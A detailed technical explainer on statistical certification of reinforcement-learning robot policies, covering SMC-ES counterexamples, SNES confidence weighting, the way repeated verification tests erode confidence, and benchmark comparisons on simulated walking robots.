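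Adding counterexamples also makes training slower, because every iteration begins by running the current policy on all of $\Sigma$. The soft actor-critic controller for the cart, which failed in nearly 14% of scenarios, would produce about 137 counterexamples in 1,000 runs. `verify` limits the slowdown by capping the number of counterexamples it keeps.

Old scenarios stay in $\Sigma$, so the solver cannot return a policy that is unsafe in any of them. Ordinary states are less protected because only the states selected by K-Medoids represent them. A repair could worsen the policy's behaviour between those selected states, and only the next test can detect this.

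### SNES: confidence as a weight

SNES stores no scenarios. In each generation, it makes 20 variants of the current policy, runs each of them once, and counts how many runs met the safety requirement. From these counts it computes its confidence $c_\text{sat}$ that the probability of meeting the requirement is high enough, using the Beta distribution described in the previous section. Belzner and Wirsing turn this confidence into a weight:

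$$\lambda = \frac{\max(0,\ c_\text{sat}-c_\text{req})}{1-c_\text{req}}$$

Here $c_\text{req}$ is the required confidence. The search then tries to increase

$$\lambda\,R-(1-\lambda)\,C$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost of safety violations. (In SMC-ES, $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. In SNES it is the weight of the reward, so a higher value means less emphasis on safety.)

If the required confidence is 98%, any lower confidence gives $\lambda=0$, and the search only tries to reduce violations. At 99%, reward and safety get equal weight, and as the confidence approaches 100%, the weight on safety approaches zero. SNES rescales the rewards and costs of each generation to the same average and spread, so the units of the reward do not affect this balance, whereas they can with an augmented Lagrangian.

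In Particle Dance, the agent has to follow a particle without colliding with it too often. Each run lasts 50 steps in a square four units wide, and coming within 0.1 units of the particle counts as a collision. At least 85% of runs must have no more than one collision (or four, in an easier version), and the required confidence is 98%. The policy is a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Belzner and Wirsing trained it for 60,000 runs, or 3,000 generations, and repeated the experiment five times.

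Every 1,000 runs, Belzner and Wirsing also froze the policy and tested it on up to 1,000 separate runs. The confidence from these tests rose during training, but they warn that SNES may produce policies that break the requirement, because reward and safety conflict in this task.

In Obstacle Run, their other task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid to reach a corner while an obstacle moves randomly. The agent loses one point per step, and 90% of runs must stay within the collision limit, again with 98% confidence. An untrained policy usually meets the requirement in Particle Dance but usually fails it in Obstacle Run, where SNES learned to satisfy it within 20,000 runs.

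### Does the confidence make a difference?

To find out, Belzner and Wirsing replaced the confidence with the plain share of runs that met the requirement, $\hat p$. The weight becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{\max(0,\ \hat p-p_\text{req})}{1-p_\text{req}}$$

where $p_\text{req}$ is the required probability. They compared the two versions on Particle Dance with a limit of one collision, repeating the experiment 12 times. The simpler version was safer than required and earned less reward, while SNES stayed closer to the 85% limit.

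They take this as evidence for using confidence, but the formulas differ in another way too. Suppose 90% of runs meet the requirement of 85%:

| Runs counted | Confidence | $\lambda$ in SNES | $\lambda$ from the plain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 97.6% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.33 |

After enough runs, safety has almost no effect on the SNES search as long as the share of safe runs stays clearly above 85%. The simpler version gives the reward full weight only if every run is safe, so it was bound to put more weight on safety. A fairer comparison would use a simple rule that also gives the reward full weight once the share is above 85%. Staying so close to the limit helps SNES earn more reward but leaves little room for error in the final test.

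### Whose confidence is it?

Each of the 20 runs in an SNES generation comes from a different variant, and none comes from the unperturbed policy that SNES eventually returns, so the confidence does not describe any particular policy. Random changes to the weights probably make most policies less safe, in which case the counts underestimate the unperturbed policy's safety, but this is not guaranteed.

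The counts must also combine several generations. Even if all 20 runs in a generation are safe, the confidence that the true share is at least 85% is only 96.7%, so $\lambda$ would always be zero. The pseudocode sets both counts to zero once, before training begins, and never resets them. (Its formula for the violations must contain a slip, though. It subtracts the running total of safe runs from the size of a single generation, so the count would soon become negative.)

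If the counts cover all of training, early policies influence the weight long after they have been replaced. Suppose the first 10,000 runs are 99% safe and the policy then deteriorates to 80%. The overall share of safe runs would take another 28,000 runs to fall to 85%. For most of that time, SNES would put nearly all the weight on reward while the current policy was violating the safety requirement.

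The opposite error appeared in Obstacle Run. Early in training, the count-based confidence was lower than the confidence from separate tests of the frozen policy. Belzner and Wirsing attribute this to the many violations at the start. They also note that the count-based confidence influences the policy that produces the next runs, and advise interpreting it with caution. The separate test at the end avoids these problems because the weights are fixed by then.

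Training scores in reinforcement learning have a similar problem. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues compared these scores with separate tests of the policy after every learning step. The training scores mostly fell outside the tests' 95% confidence intervals. In two of their benchmarks, the policy at the peak of the training curve was also much worse than the best policy from the same run. They attribute the mismatch to random exploration, small samples, and a policy that keeps changing while the scores are collected. In rare cases the curves did match the tests, but one could only tell by running the tests.

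### Counterexamples compared with a confidence weight

A counterexample shows where the policy fails, while the SNES weight only sets how much safety matters overall. The difference is largest when failures are rare. If each run has a 1% chance of a violation, 82% of generations with 20 runs contain no violations, so they give SNES no information about how to make the policy safer. SMC-ES keeps a rare failure in $\Sigma$ and replays it at every iteration. For a tolerance of 1%, counterexamples look like the better choice. The SNES experiments allowed violations in 10% or 15% of runs, and at those rates a generation usually contains some.

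However, the weight has practical advantages. It comes from runs that the search needs anyway, whereas each successful SMC-ES test requires more than 1,000 extra runs. It doesn't need a simulator that can replay stored disturbances. And because SNES aims for a required safety rate instead of perfect safety on a list of scenarios, a few scenarios where safety is impossible do not stop it.

SNES has no natural stopping point because it cannot detect when the reward has reached its maximum. Belzner and Wirsing suggest making a minimum reward a constraint, so that training could stop once the policy meets every requirement with enough confidence. SMC-ES does much the same when it tests the promised reward together with safety.

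### Statistical checks during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also use test results. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) is statistical model checking applied to a neural-network policy. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a method that interrupts training at regular intervals and estimates how well the policy does from different starting regions, using one representative state for each. Training then concentrates on the weak regions, either by starting more runs there or by learning more often from stored runs that began there.

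One of its test problems is Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The natural objective is the probability of reaching the goal, but a reward given only at the goal is too rare for standard training. Researchers therefore use a substitute reward, such as 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing. If the penalty for crashing is too high, the car learns to drive in circles. The checks can measure the probability of reaching the goal directly, so they can correct training that uses a substitute reward.

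This method needs a wide range of starting states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with a method called RARE. It saves promising states that the policy visits during training, tests the policy from each of them, and later starts new training runs there. On one Racetrack map, RARE's policy reached the goal with probability 0.74. The probability was 0.5 for deep Q-learning, a standard method that always started from the original states, and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states without checking how well the policy does there.

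The group also measured how difficult cases can distort training. They designed a map with a narrow passage where even the best policy would often crash. When RARE chose states only by their poor results, it trained in this passage too often. The full method chooses states by their estimated regret, which is the gap between the current result and the best possible one. It approximates the best possible result with the best seen so far from similar states. With this correction, RARE spent less time in the passage and performed significantly better. SMC-ES has no such correction, so it treats a score of 300 points as equally bad whether the best possible score in that scenario is 300 or 450.

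RARE also gives the original starting states extra weight so that the policy doesn't forget the task it will be evaluated on. SMC-ES relies on its initial K-Medoids selection to prevent this forgetting.

These results come from small worlds with finitely many states. Gros and colleagues average only over training runs that produced a policy able to reach the goal, so the averages measure how good the successful policies are, but not how reliably the method produces one.

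The checks also require many runs. During training, RARE estimates each probability to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which can take roughly 400 to 740 runs per state, depending on the statistical method. It keeps 151 states on the Maze map, so one round of checks could take 60,000 to 110,000 runs, while the entire training consists of 100,000.

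## What repeated testing does to the confidence

In the cart example, two policies failed their tests and SMC-ES certified the third. The certificate's 99% confidence applies to a single test. But SMC-ES tested three policies and would have returned the first one that passed, so it had up to three chances to certify a bad policy.

### From one call to many

Here, a policy is bad if its violation probability is above $\varepsilon$. A verification call passes a bad policy with probability at most $\delta$, whatever happened in earlier calls. This holds in SMC-ES because each call draws new scenarios after the search has fixed the weights. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for its own tests, conditional on all data, candidates and decisions before each test.

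A bad policy can get through at the first call, or at the second, and so on. If the loop makes at most $K$ calls, these chances add up to

$$\Pr(\text{the loop returns a bad policy}) \le K\delta$$

A later call happens only if all earlier candidates failed, which lowers the bound slightly, to $1-(1-\delta)^K$. With $\delta=1\%$ and ten calls, the bound is 9.6%. The loop reaches this bound if all ten candidates are bad and each has exactly a 1% chance of passing.

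Proposition 1 in the SMC-ES paper by Curcio and colleagues states that any policy the algorithm returns is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-solution, with the same $\delta$ that the algorithm uses in every call to `verify`. The proof uses the theorem about `verify`, which covers one call, and does not mention the earlier calls. It therefore supports a confidence of $1-\delta$ in each test, but it does not show that a complete run of SMC-ES ends with a bad policy with probability at most $\delta$, which is probably the guarantee a user wants. For a similar loop, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013) state explicitly in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* that the probability in their theorem covers all the samples drawn during the whole run.

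The same question arises for the method of Esposito and colleagues, from which SMC-ES takes `verify`. *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems*, the doctoral thesis of Picchiami, one of those colleagues, states the guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ for the design algorithm as a whole. If that method corrects for repeated calls, SMC-ES does not include the correction.

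The later papers have the same gap. In Curr-ES, Curcio and colleagues restart the test from scratch after each failure and conclude that the guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes. They are right that the failed policies get no guarantee, but testing stopped because the final policy passed, so the earlier attempts still affect the confidence in it. Cao and colleagues adopt the guarantee for the output of the whole Curr-ES procedure.

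This objection is an inference from the pseudocode and the proof, not a published refutation, and it doesn't show that any certified policy is bad. The effect is well documented. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) demonstrates it for AI systems that analyse data and must pass a check after every update. If every new version is slightly worse than the limit allows, the chance that at least one passes and is deployed grows with each update, even when each check has 99.5% confidence.

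### How bad can the returned policy be?

The 9.6% figure requires ten candidates that are all barely over the limit. A policy that fails more often is much less likely to survive even one test. This table assumes that all candidates have the same violation probability and that each must complete 459 clean runs:

| Violation probability of every candidate | Passes one test | One of 10 passes | One of 100 passes |
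|---|---|---|---|
| just over 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1.1% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 47% |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 5% | under one in a billion | under one in a billion | under one in 100 million |

Repeated testing weakens the certificate for policies near the 1% failure limit but does not let through grossly unsafe ones. If the loop tests 100 policies that each fail in 1.1% of scenarios, it has a nearly even chance of returning one of them. That policy would fail in 11 scenarios out of 1,000 instead of the permitted 10, which hardly matters in practice. A policy that fails in 5% of scenarios has practically no chance of passing, however many times the test is repeated.

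A loop that works well should return a bad policy less often than the table indicates, because its candidates improve. Suppose the first three have violation probabilities of 5%, 2% and 1.2%, and every later one is within the limit. The chance of returning a bad policy is then about 0.4%, which is below $\delta$ without any correction. The risk is greatest when the search stalls just above the limit, for instance because each repair creates a new flaw of about the same size elsewhere.

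### Spreading δ over the calls

The standard repair is to make the tests stricter as their number grows. Alamo and colleagues call their version sequential probabilistic validation. Call number $k$ gets its own error allowance $\delta_k$, and the allowances add up to no more than $\delta$ even if the loop never ends. One suitable choice is

$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$. The proof is the same addition as before, with $\delta_k$ in place of $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ever passes is then within the limit.

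For the tenth call and $\delta=1\%$, the allowance is about 0.006%, and the zero-failure formula gives 966 clean runs instead of 459. Other schedules divide the allowance differently. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{2.11\,(k+1)\ln^2(k+1)}$$

which shrinks more slowly. If the tester sets a maximum of ten calls in advance, each can simply get a tenth of $\delta$. For the zero-failure test with $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$, these choices give:

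| Call | No correction | $\delta_k$ falls with $k^2$ | Slower schedule | At most ten calls, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 508 | 529 | 688 |
| 2 | 459 | 646 | 661 | 688 |
| 10 | 459 | 966 | 946 | 688 |
| 100 | 459 | 1,425 | 1,297 | not allowed |

The number of runs depends on the logarithm of the allowance, so even the hundredth call needs about three times as many runs as an uncorrected one. Over ten calls, the $k^2$ schedule adds at most about 3,500 runs. In the earlier example with 100 training scenarios and 200 variants, the search uses that many in seven iterations.

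Chamanbaz and colleagues also fix the maximum number of rounds in advance. They make the allowance proportional to $k^{-0.1}$, so it falls very slowly, and report that this takes 5% to 15% fewer runs than an earlier schedule for unlimited rounds. Their algorithm reserves half of $\delta$ for the last round, where it returns a solution without testing it. It can do this only because the problems are convex and a separate theorem covers the untested solution. Neural networks don't satisfy that theorem's conditions, so SMC-ES would have to test every candidate. It could then use all of $\delta$ for the tests.

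The schedule of Alamo and colleagues is more general. They set

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{\xi(\alpha)\,k^\alpha}, \qquad \xi(\alpha)=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{j^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha>1$$

and let call $k$ tolerate up to $m_k=\lfloor ak\rfloor$ violations, where $a$ is a number the designer chooses. The sample size comes from the same formula as for a single test that forgives failures, with $m_k$ and $\delta_k$ in place of $m$ and $\delta$. With $\alpha=2$ and $a=0$ this is the zero-failure schedule, except that a small approximation raises the tenth call from 966 runs to 971.

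Tolerating violations matters because zero-failure tests that grow longer with each call can reject good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 38% chance of passing the zero-failure test at the tenth call. With $a=0.75$, the test at the tenth call takes 2,837 runs but allows up to seven violations, so the same policy passes about 99% of the time.

Alamo and colleagues use a deliberately simple design task to show how severe the problem can get. The best design violates the requirement in about 7.4% of cases, within the tolerance of 10%. Even so, they prove that with $\delta$ at 0.01%, strict testing has a more than 98% chance of finding no acceptable design in a million rounds. The forgiving version eventually succeeds if the search keeps a steady chance of producing designs clearly within the limit.

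They also tried it on a practical problem, fitting upper and lower bounds to a random curve with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. The second candidate passed a test of 2,231 samples that allowed one violation.

SMC-ES would have to change more than its test to use this version, because the solver would still try to repair every counterexample after a failed test.

### Fresh scenarios, longer tests and a final test

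SMC-ES uses fresh scenarios for every call, which is essential but does not correct for the added chance of a pass when many candidates are tested. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with $N$ candidates and $N$ tasks, where each candidate can solve only one task, a different one for each, and a test consists of one randomly drawn task. If the tester keeps using the same task, one candidate is certain to pass. If the tester draws a new task each time, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-1/N)^N$. For $N=100$ this is 63%, although each candidate has only a 1% chance of passing. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) therefore requires validation scenarios that are independent of the controller, and a designer who validates several candidates must also divide the confidence parameter among the attempts.

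A much better defence is that the SMC-ES test is stricter than it needs to be. With 1,000 clean runs, each call passes a bad policy with probability at most 0.0043%, so the loop could make about 230 calls before the total probability of passing a bad policy reached 1%. The stated confidence is correct as long as the loop makes fewer calls than that.

This defence depends on how `verify` happens to work, which the proof does not rely on. If someone reimplemented SMC-ES with the shorter test of 459 runs, the theorem about single calls would still hold, but this defence would be lost.

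The extra runs also can't both lower the limit to 0.46% and cover repeated calls. That limit holds with 99% confidence only for a single call. If the loop may make up to ten calls, the limit that holds for the result with the same confidence is 0.69%. For up to 100 calls it is 0.92%, so covering the repetition uses up nearly all of the extra strictness.

The simplest remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and add one test at the end. Once SMC-ES returns a policy, the tester freezes it, draws 459 new scenarios and issues the certificate only if the policy fails in none of them. The earlier tests then only help choose the policy, so their number no longer affects the confidence. With 100 attempts at a 1.1% failure rate, the loop returns a bad policy 47% of the time, but the chance that it does so and the policy also passes the final test is only 0.3%.

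If a policy fails the final test, is repaired, and then gets another final test, the repeated testing again reduces the confidence. A tester who wants to allow for further final tests can give the first one half of $\delta$, the second a quarter, and so on. The first test then requires 528 runs without a failure, and the second requires 597.

For the final test, the tester can also decide on 5,000 runs in advance and publish the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval instead of a pass or fail result. With two violations, that limit is about 0.17% at 99% confidence. For a policy that fails very rarely, this is more informative than "at most 1%".

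A final test works less well for a controller that keeps learning after deployment, because it has no final version. Curcio and colleagues plan to study continuous fine-tuning of SMC-ES policies on physical hardware. If every update needs a new certificate, the number of tests has no fixed limit, and a schedule such as $\delta_k=6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ would have to run for the controller's whole life.

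### When the region grows in stages

Curr-ES runs the loop many times. After each success, it enlarges the operating region (the set of initial states that the certificate covers) along one axis and tries to verify a policy for the larger region. If that fails, it goes back to the last verified policy and region, stops enlarging along that axis and moves on to the next.

Stages that pass at the first attempt do not each add another 1% to the error. Suppose a procedure stops for good at its first failed test. When it first reaches a bad policy, either the policy fails and the procedure stops, or the policy passes by luck, with a chance of at most 1%. The chance of any wrong certificate is therefore at most 1%, even after 50 stages. Statisticians use the same reasoning in clinical trials, where it is known as fixed-sequence testing.

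Each failed test after which the procedure continues can add another percentage point to the bound. For a run with 40 successful calls and at most 15 failed ones, the bound is 16%, rather than the 55% obtained by counting 1% for every call.

Failures are unavoidable in Curcio and colleagues' Curr-ES, because the procedure ends only when every axis has had an unsuccessful stage. The quadrotor has 12 axes, and each of these stages can include several calls. Enlarging the region also makes the task harder until the policy no longer passes, so the last candidates are likely to be close to the limit, where repeated testing tends to help a candidate most. The procedure returns to the last accepted region whenever a later stage fails, so a lucky pass stands unless a still larger region passes later.

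Suppose that Curr-ES has reached the largest region it can handle, and that any further enlargement would give a violation probability of 1.1%. If it makes 60 more calls before giving up on all axes, the probability that at least one of these enlargements passes is 31% when each test requires 459 clean runs, and below 0.1% when each requires 1,000. If a schedule is used, the calls should be numbered continuously across all stages, because restarting at $k=1$ would give every stage the full $\delta$ again. It is easier to run a single test on the final region.

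### Choosing the best of several verified policies

An engineer may run SMC-ES 20 times from different random starting weights and pick the policy with the highest certified reward. Even if each certificate has a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong can be as high as 18% if the runs are independent.

The choice may also favour policies whose promised reward is too high. The promised reward is based on the lowest reward in the training set, so it may be inflated if the training scenarios happened to be easy. The test usually detects this, but if it does not, the inflated figure makes the policy more likely to be chosen. A policy that takes more risks to earn more reward is also more likely to be chosen.

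*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this problem for systems that generate several possible actions and test each one before use. With $k$ candidates and an error rate of $\alpha$ per test, the chance of admitting a bad one can reach $k\alpha$. If the tests all succeed or fail together, it stays at $\alpha$. Testing twenty nearly identical policies on the same scenarios would keep the chance close to $\alpha$, but policies from different starting weights may fail in different scenarios.

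The engineer can avoid the problem by ranking the 20 policies by their training rewards and testing only the top-ranked one. That single test has its usual error rate. If the policy fails, testing the runner-up is a second attempt and raises the overall error rate.

To compare all 20 policies after testing, the engineer can divide $\delta$ by 20, which raises the number of clean runs required from 459 to 757. Alamo and colleagues prove that this works even if all the policies share one set of scenarios, provided that the policies are fixed before anyone draws the set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that passes is within the limit, so the engineer may choose among them by any criterion, such as reward or smoothness. Testing 400 policies requires only 1,055 clean runs.

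Alamo and colleagues applied this approach to their curve-fitting problem, with 400 candidates and $\delta$ set to one in a million. They chose the best candidate that was correct on all 1,981 shared samples. They then checked it on ten times as many new samples and found five violations, a rate of 0.025%, compared with the permitted 1%.

Tests in runs that end without a certificate also give bad policies chances to pass by chance alone. If an engineer runs SMC-ES ten times, gets one certified policy and reports only that run, bad policies have had at least as many opportunities to pass as in one long run with the same total number of tests. The certificate should therefore include the number of tests that came before it, counting those in abandoned runs, unless a final independent test has made that number irrelevant.

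## Results and costs on simulated benchmarks

Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on simulated robots long used to compare learning algorithms. They set $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$ throughout and obtained a certified policy for each of the 24 tasks they report: six standard tasks, six with a speed limit, and a noisy version of each of these 12.

### The robots and what counts as a failure

The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a figure with arms and legs. Each earns reward mainly for moving forward, minus a charge for effort. The sizes below are for the versions that Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, use, and the limits are the benchmark's usual defaults:

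| Robot | Numbers in the state | Motor commands | Safe as long as | 1,000 steps last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | torso is 1 to 2 m high | 15 s |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | torso is 0.2 to 1 m high | 50 s |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | torso is 0.8 to 2 m high and leans less than 1 radian | 8 s |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | torso is above 0.7 m and leans less than 0.2 radians | 8 s |

For three of the robots, leaving the safe range usually means falling over. Ant's torso, however, is a ball with a radius of 0.25 metres, so its centre can hardly sink below 0.2 metres even when the robot lies on its back. For Ant, the safe range in effect detects only jumps that are too high, and only the reward bound would detect a robot stuck upside down.

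The benchmark gives a bonus for every step in the safe range, by default five points for Humanoid and one for the others. SMC-ES trains without the bonus, but Curcio and colleagues add it back to the scores they report so that they can compare them with published scores. A Humanoid score of 12,240 therefore includes 5,000 points for staying in the safe range.

The other two standard tasks are the single and double inverted pendulums, for which SMC-ES certified bounds of 1,000 and 9,358.94 points, respectively. Zhan and colleagues list averages of about 9,360 for the best methods on the double pendulum, so these tasks are too easy to distinguish between good methods.

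### Ready-made policies under the same test

Curcio and colleagues also ran their statistical test on all the official policies for the four walking robots in RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of policies that other people had trained. They checked only whether the robot stayed in its safe range. The collection covers seven algorithms but lacks three of the Humanoid policies.

| Robot | Policies tested | Passed | Algorithms that passed |
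|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 | none |
| Ant | 7 | 1 | ARS |
| Walker2d | 7 | 1 | TD3 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 | ARS, PPO, TD3, TQC |

Six of the 25 policies passed. ARS, the improved random search of Mania and colleagues, passed on two of its three robots, while soft actor-critic failed on all four. One policy per algorithm and robot is too few to rank the algorithms, but the results show that well-known, freely available policies often fail at least once in about a thousand runs.

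The failures may be less serious than they look in the table, because a test of this length usually rejects even a policy that falls only once in a thousand runs. Curcio and colleagues give no failure rates for these policies. A pass is easier to get than an SMC-ES certificate, because the test has no reward requirement and a robot that stood still would pass.

### Verified bounds and published averages

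To compare rewards, Curcio and colleagues copied the scores of ten reinforcement-learning algorithms from earlier papers. The strongest are DSAC-T, DACER and TD7. DSAC-T is a refined soft actor-critic, and DACER generates actions with a diffusion model. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) built TD7 in *For SALE* by adding four components to the older method TD3. The last column covers a later extension of DSAC-T by Zhan and colleagues, which Curcio and colleagues did not include even though it appeared eight months before their SMC-ES comparison.

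| Robot | SMC-ES, verified bound | DSAC-T, average | DACER, average | TD7, average | DSAC-E, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,829 | 11,888 | 10,281 | 12,542 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 7,086 | 9,108 | 10,133 | 8,640 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 6,424 | 6,701 | 7,397 | 7,780 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,660 or 3,688 | 4,104 | 4,075 | 3,901 |

Among the algorithms that Curcio and colleagues list, SMC-ES ranks first on Humanoid, third on Walker2d and Hopper, and fifth on Ant. If DSAC-E is added to the list, SMC-ES drops one place on every robot.

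Comparing the certified policy's bound with the baselines' average scores favours the baselines. At least 99% of the certified Humanoid policy's runs should score 12,240 or more. If no run scores below zero, the policy's average is at least 99% of 12,240, or about 12,118, which is still higher than DACER's average. The Humanoid result is therefore strong, though the policy's average may or may not exceed DSAC-E's.

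The same reasoning does not explain the Ant result, where SMC-ES very probably found a policy that moves the Ant more slowly than the best reinforcement-learning methods do. To match TD7, the certified policy's average would have to be 56% above its bound. But without added noise, runs differ only in small random changes to the starting pose and speed, so a reliable policy should score much the same in most of them.

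Nobody has measured a comparable lower bound for TD7 or DACER. Curcio and colleagues put a cross beside every baseline in their table of rewards, but the cross means only that the policy has no certificate, not that it failed a test. A policy without a certificate could have a bound far below its average. In the Curr-ES experiments with the cart, Curcio and colleagues found that the worst runs of the four reinforcement-learning policies scored between 8 and 11 points, while the worst for Curr-ES scored about 450. TD7 may do better than those four policies, because Fujimoto and colleagues guard against unstable policies by keeping the one whose worst score over a handful of training runs is highest.

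### One policy against an average over several

The comparison is also biased in favour of SMC-ES. Curcio and colleagues describe the 5 to 10 random seeds behind the published averages as scenarios. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, each of the five seeds is a separate training run that produces its own policy. Every 15,000 iterations, they score the current policy by its average over ten runs, and they keep the highest scores from the last tenth of training. Fujimoto and colleagues average over ten separate trials.

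A published average over training runs describes what a user can expect from an algorithm, including the unlucky attempts. TD7's average on Ant has a 95% confidence interval of ±966 points. SMC-ES has only one reported result per task, with no spread over training runs, so it is unclear whether 12,240 is typical or lucky. The certificate describes how one policy's performance varies between scenarios, but not how much performance varies between training runs. The failed searches of Mania and colleagues show that variation between runs can be large.

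The best evidence on repeated training comes from the very small networks. Cao and colleagues trained five network sizes on the cart and the quadrotor at two control rates, and the evolution strategy found a verified policy in 17 of 20 cases. All three failures were on the quadrotor with the smallest networks. A safe form of soft actor-critic produced a passing policy in one of 20 cases, although the group checked its policies only for safety and only on the initial region. This suggests that the loop succeeds fairly reliably on those two machines, but it does not show the spread of scores on Humanoid.

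Copied scores are also hard to compare. Soft actor-critic averages 9,336 on Humanoid according to Zhan and colleagues, but 6,555 according to Fujimoto and colleagues. Curcio and colleagues report both values and mention different benchmark versions and chance in training as possible reasons for the gap. Since one baseline can differ by 42% between papers, SMC-ES's 1% lead over DSAC-T on Walker2d is not evidence that it performs better.

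### Walking under a speed limit

The next six tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. They use the same walking robots plus HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Swimmer (a jointed chain in a fluid). The robot still earns reward for speed, but each step above a set speed adds one to a separate count of violations.

Algorithms built for these tasks usually allow some violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) allows 25 per run, a customary number, and a fall ends the run but does not count as a violation. SMC-ES allows no steps above the limit and also requires the robots that can fall to stay upright.

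Curcio and colleagues compared it with eight safe-learning algorithms. For each robot, this table gives the one with the fewest violations:

| Robot | SMC-ES, verified bound | Best baseline | Its average violations | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | CPPO-PID | 0 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | TRPO-Lag | 3.63 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO | 3.72 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP | 5.37 | 1,716 |
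| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | PPO-Lag | 0 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 158 | PCPO | 17.31 | 60 |

SMC-ES had no violations in any of its final tests, and its rewards are within about 8% of these baselines or better. On Swimmer, it earns more than twice as much, and more than any of the eight baselines. Both Humanoid scores include the 5,000-point bonus, which makes the relative gap between them look smaller. Without the bonus, SMC-ES guarantees 1,288 points and CPPO-PID averages 1,621.

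Most of the baselines roughly achieved what they were designed to do, which was to keep violations within an allowance. Of the 48 average violation counts that Curcio and colleagues list, 44 are below 25. An algorithm with an allowance has no reason to give up speed to reach zero violations, so the table shows that SMC-ES solves a stricter problem.

Two of the 48 averages are zero, for CPPO-PID on Humanoid and PPO-Lag on HalfCheetah. Both policies also have a higher average reward than the SMC-ES bound, so reinforcement learning can apparently reach zero violations on some of these tasks. But the averages come from ten assessments per policy, and ten runs without a violation show, with 99% confidence, only that the violation probability is at most 37%. SMC-ES required more than 1,000 such runs. Running the SMC-ES test on those two policies would have been more informative than comparing their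 averages.

### Adding noise to sensors and motors

The noisy versions multiply every sensor reading by a random factor with a standard deviation of 1% and add a random error to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 1% of the command's range. Curcio and colleagues lowered the learning rates but otherwise left the method unchanged.

| Robot | Standard task, no noise | Standard task, noise | Speed limit, no noise | Speed limit, noise |
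|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 (−10%) | 6,288 | 6,336 (+1%) |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 (−11%) | 3,016 | 2,988 (−1%) |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 (−27%) | 3,099 | 3,002 (−3%) |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 (−13%) | 1,574 | 1,644 (+4%) |
| HalfCheetah | | | 2,956 | 2,811 (−5%) |
| Swimmer | | | 158 | 94 (−41%) |

Noise reduces a fast robot's performance more than a slow one's, which makes sense if fast gaits leave less room for error. Swimmer is an exception, which Curcio and colleagues don't explain. The pendulums' performance barely dropped.

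Two of the bounds went up with noise. Noise should not make a task easier, so the search must have missed better policies in the noise-free versions, including one at least 4% better on Hopper. Each bound comes from a single certified policy, so differences of a few per cent between any of these numbers are probably within the variation between training runs.

The noise is also mild because it is proportional to the reading. A 1% error nearly vanishes when the reading is close to zero, as a lean angle is when the robot is upright. Real sensors often have a constant offset as well. The tests also don't vary friction, mass or delays, which are common reasons for a simulated policy to fail on a real machine.

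### What the certificates cost

SMC-ES ran on a university cluster of 32-core computers. Curcio and colleagues estimated the time on a single core by multiplying the average length of a simulation by the number of simulations in each iteration, then adding up the iterations. They took the reinforcement learning times from Fujimoto and colleagues, who used one graphics card and a desktop processor.

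| Robot | SMC-ES, up to 1,000 cores | SMC-ES, one core | Reinforcement learning, one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.6 hours | about 10,911 hours | 5 to 20 hours |
| Ant | 8.7 hours | about 5,754 hours | 4 to 18 hours |
| Walker2d | 8.1 hours | about 3,205 hours | 4 to 18 hours |
| Hopper | 7.5 hours | about 2,891 hours | 4 to 18 hours |

On a cluster, producing a Humanoid policy takes about as long as it does with the slower reinforcement-learning methods. On one core, it would take 15 months. Assuming three cents per core-hour, 1,000 cores for 16.6 hours would cost about $500, which is a lot for a benchmark but very little for an aircraft or a surgical robot.

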